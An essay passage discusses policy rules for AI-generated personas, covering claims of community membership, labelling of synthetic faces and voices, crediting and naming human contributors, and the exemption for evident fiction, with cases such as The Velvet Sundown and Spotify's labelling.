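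Claiming to belong to a community can mislead people even without a story. The personas of the Hiroshima poet Yasusada and JT LeRoy took attention and sympathy from people whose histories they imitated. The British proposal treats "Are you a woman?" as a role question, which is right in a game. But in an online group for women who have left violent men, members may describe where they live because of the answer. A rule based only on the question's wording will miss this difference in danger.

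This rule needn't leave AI characters with no accent, religion or country, or with whatever identity their makers consider normal. Portraying a Haitian grandmother in a language course that says she is artificial is different from joining a Haitian migrants' forum and writing "we". If nine Haitian refugees who feared for their relatives created one persona to tell their stories together, it would represent a real community that had agreed to be represented, so it wouldn't take anyone's place. But it would still mislead readers if it were presented as a tenth refugee. Introducing it as a character created by nine refugees would protect their names and tell readers how many witnesses there are.

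### Faces, credit and responsibility

Labelling realistic AI-generated faces and voices would correct the mistake The Velvet Sundown's listeners made when they became fans of four men who didn't exist. The main objection is that a label can prejudice people against good work, and Spotify's exclusion of labelled artists from recommendations adds a commercial penalty. For example, a songwriter might record her own songs but use a generated face because a former partner is looking for her. Under Spotify's rules, she would get the same badge and lose the same recommendations as a band with no human singer, and listeners may wrongly assume that she doesn't sing. She could use a drawing instead, which the badge doesn't cover. Platforms could also let her state that the face is artificial and the voice is human, without asking her to publish her name.

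Martha Wash's missing credit is the best precedent for a duty to name contributors. That duty can't sensibly extend to everyone whose recordings trained a song generator, but it can cover people who knowingly worked on the song and want credit, which leaves room for ghostwriters who have agreed to stay hidden. In 2024 Randy Travis, who had lost most of his speech after a stroke, released a song in which AI gave his voice to a performance by another singer, James Dupré. Travis is a real singer who approved the song, so his case is very different from that of an invented singer. But if someone builds a persona's voice on a session singer's performance in the same way, listeners who admire the phrasing are admiring the session singer's work.

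Naming the person or company behind an AI persona gives people harmed by it someone to complain to. It would also have made Tim Boucher's hoax much harder, since he could pose as The Velvet Sundown's spokesman only because nobody knew who its real one was. The strongest objection is that some creators need to stay anonymous. In 2024 Venezuelan journalists who feared arrest used two openly AI-generated newsreaders to present their reports. They didn't have to name themselves, because Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, answered for the project in public. A songwriter without such an organisation could give her name to a platform or publisher, which would reveal it only under a court order. She would have to trust the company to keep her details safe, and someone in serious danger may reasonably refuse.

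### Fiction and pen names

The exemption for evident fiction and human pen names applies to all the other rules. Without it, a platform might label Gorillaz, make a parody politician explain the joke, or treat a novelist's pen name as fraud. Under these rules, Coral Hart could keep all her pen names but could not use an invented life as a selling point.

The word "evident" causes trouble because makers may call a persona art or satire only after somebody has caught them, as The Velvet Sundown's did. Spotify avoids arguments about intention by asking whether the artist looks like a real person. This test is easy to apply, but it misclassifies a drawn singer with a believable false biography, and possibly a photorealistic one whose act is plainly a joke. A better test is what an ordinary audience member would believe on first meeting the persona, regardless of what its maker intended or experts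 could work out.

That test has its own problem, because a persona's audience can change. Suppose a comedian creates a photorealistic country singer who claims to have been married 40 times, and everyone who follows the comedian gets the joke. Somebody then posts one of the sad songs without the biography, and thousands of strangers write to console the singer on his divorce. The comedian hasn't lied to his followers, but he now knows that the strangers think the singer is real, and if he answers them in character, he is deceiving them.
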